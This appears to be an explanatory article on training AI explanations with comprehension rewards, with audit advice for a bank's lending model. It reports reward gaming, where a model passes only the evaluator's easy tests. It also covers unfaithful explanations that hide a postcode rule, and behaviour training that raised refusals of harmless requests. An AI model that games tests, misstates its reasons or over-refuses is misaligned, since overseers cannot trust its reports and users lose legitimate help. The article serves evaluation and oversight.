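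Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how a reward based on easy cases can go wrong. Evaluators usually tried a few simple inputs, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs for passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%. Chandna and colleagues point out that the experiment also cut some problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have contributed.

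The bank can find hard cases before training starts by fitting the best one-line rule it can to the model's past decisions and collecting the applications where the rule and the model disagree. It can make these cases a large part of the test, and it should report the score on them separately.

### Useful but unfaithful explanations

A comprehension reward can also favour an explanation that gives the wrong reason. In the earlier postcode example, an explanation that cites low income can predict most refusals even if the model used the postcode. Trainees may remember an income threshold more easily than a list of postcodes, in which case the unfaithful explanation earns the higher reward and further training makes it more common.

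A manager who reads the explanations to check for unfair treatment would then miss the postcode rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can hide such failures and give users unjustified confidence in the model.

The sign of this problem is that predictions fail when the stated reason changes but the decision doesn't. The bank can test for it on the model without recruiting anyone. It takes 100 refused applications and raises only the income, then restores the income and changes only the postcode. If the first change reverses 5 decisions and the second reverses 80, income is not the main reason. The test takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training. It can't prove that an explanation is faithful, because the model may depend on something nobody thought to change.

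### Making the model easier to predict

If training can change the model as well as its explanations, it can raise a prediction score by simplifying the model's behaviour. For example, users could perfectly predict a lending model that refused every application.

In *Self-CTRL* (June 2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues trained the explanations and behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter language model to agree. The training data contained 756 requests that test safety rules.

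1. In one prompt, the model states a rule for how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination.
2. In a separate prompt, it responds to a request from that category.
3. Eight judges decide whether the response follows the rule. They are copies of the same model with instructions to take different ethical views, so that a vague rule is less likely to satisfy them all. The reward is their average score.
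4. Explanation training compares eight possible rules with one response and reinforces the rules that fit. Behaviour training compares eight possible responses with one rule and reinforces the responses that fit. Mixed training does both.

Another language model then predicted whether the trained model would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. (The column for accuracy with the rule follows from the other two.)

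| | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Normalised simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | 71% | −0.09 |
| Explanation training | 73.2% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | 72% | −0.29 |

After explanation training, observers who hadn't seen the rule could predict the model about as well as before, and the rule became very informative. Behaviour training made the model more predictable to observers who hadn't seen the rule. Pres and colleagues think this happened because the original rules were vague, so responses that satisfied them drifted towards general caution, which observers can guess without the rule. In a comparison run, the judge rewarded responses the model would endorse, without referring to any stated rule. Prediction accuracy without the rule reached 81.5%, so the improvement didn't depend on the rule.

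The explanation scored lower because the gain measures only how much the explanation improves on the observer's own guess. Pres and colleagues regard this partly as a quirk of the measure, which assumes that behaviour stays fixed. But even if accuracy without the rule had stayed at 73.0%, the rule would not have helped, because the gain after behaviour training would have been about −0.03.

Behaviour training reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from at most 3% to 10%, despite an extra reward for engaging with requests. A designer may want such a change, but should count it as a change to the model and not as a better explanation.

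The sign of this failure is rising accuracy among people who see no explanation. The simplest precaution is to keep the model fixed while training the explainer. If the model has to change, the designer should test people without explanations on both the old and new versions.

In one failure of explanation training, a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. The model wrote it both before and after training, but after training its stated rule prohibited only unrelated severe harms, such as hacking credit cards. All eight judges accepted this rule, although they had been instructed to reject irrelevant ones. In other runs, models tended to say only that they tried to "be safe". When Pres and colleagues used a different model that complied with almost everything, vague and precise rules could earn similar scores because the rules had few refusals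 to explain.

The method worked better in an experiment where a program could calculate the agreement exactly. The model imitated flips of biased coins and stated each coin's chance of landing heads. Its reward was higher when the stated chance fitted its own flips. R² measured how closely the stated chances matched the flips, with 1 being a perfect match. On coins left out of this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as after direct training on the true chances.

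### Is a comprehension reward safer than an approval reward?

A test of the user's understanding is clearly a better reward than the user's approval in one respect. The explanation has just influenced the person who gives approval, so a convincing falsehood can raise the reward. A test is scored against an answer key, and if the explanation can't alter the key, convincing the user of a falsehood lowers the score on any question where the falsehood matters. Hindsight ratings, given once the outcome is known, have some of the same protection, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

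The protection is weaker when the answer key is the model's own output. A trainee who believes a wrong lending decision is right will predict it correctly and earn the full reward. Training can also alter the answer key if it can change the model.

A comprehension reward also measures only the understanding that the test covers. The bank's trainees predict whether the model will accept or refuse, so the reward doesn't measure whether they can tell if the model's reasons are fair or when to ask a colleague. Ratings are a poor measure of learning, but a low rating can point to a problem that the test's designers didn't anticipate. The bank should keep collecting ratings and comments to find such problems, but shouldn't train on them.

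A comprehension reward is therefore safer if the test has an independent answer key and includes the cases where a misleading explanation would do harm. Measuring users' accuracy when a mostly correct AI assists them meets the first condition but not the second. A bank that trained on this measure could end up with the same persuasive explainer that ratings would have produced, and might trust it more because the score looks objective.

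### An audit list

The audit needs new users, and questions that nobody has used to train or tune the policy. People should take the tests because, as Adak and colleagues warn, a language model that checks the explanations may share biases with the one that supplied the reward. If the policy fails and the designer retrains it, the next audit needs new questions.

1. Held-out transfer items. Test users without help on a kind of case that was absent from training. Reject the policy if it beats the fixed rule only on familiar cases.
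2. Cases where the AI is wrong. Make these about half of a separate assisted test, and report agreement with right and wrong answers separately. Detecting a 10-point rise in agreement with wrong answers takes about 392 such answers per group, or about 40 users judging ten wrong cases each, if their answers are roughly independent.
3. A no-explanation control. Randomly assign some users to the same cases, study time and tests without explanations. Look at hard cases separately, and if training changed the model, include its original version.
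4. A faithfulness test. Change the stated reason and its likely rivals one at a time, keeping the cases realistic, and see which changes alter the model's output. An explanation that fails may still help people predict the model, but nobody should use it to judge whether the model's reasons are acceptable.
5. A delayed retest. Give every group new questions several weeks later, without help, and compare dropout as well as scores. If the learned policy's lead over the fixed rule has gone by then, use the fixed rule.
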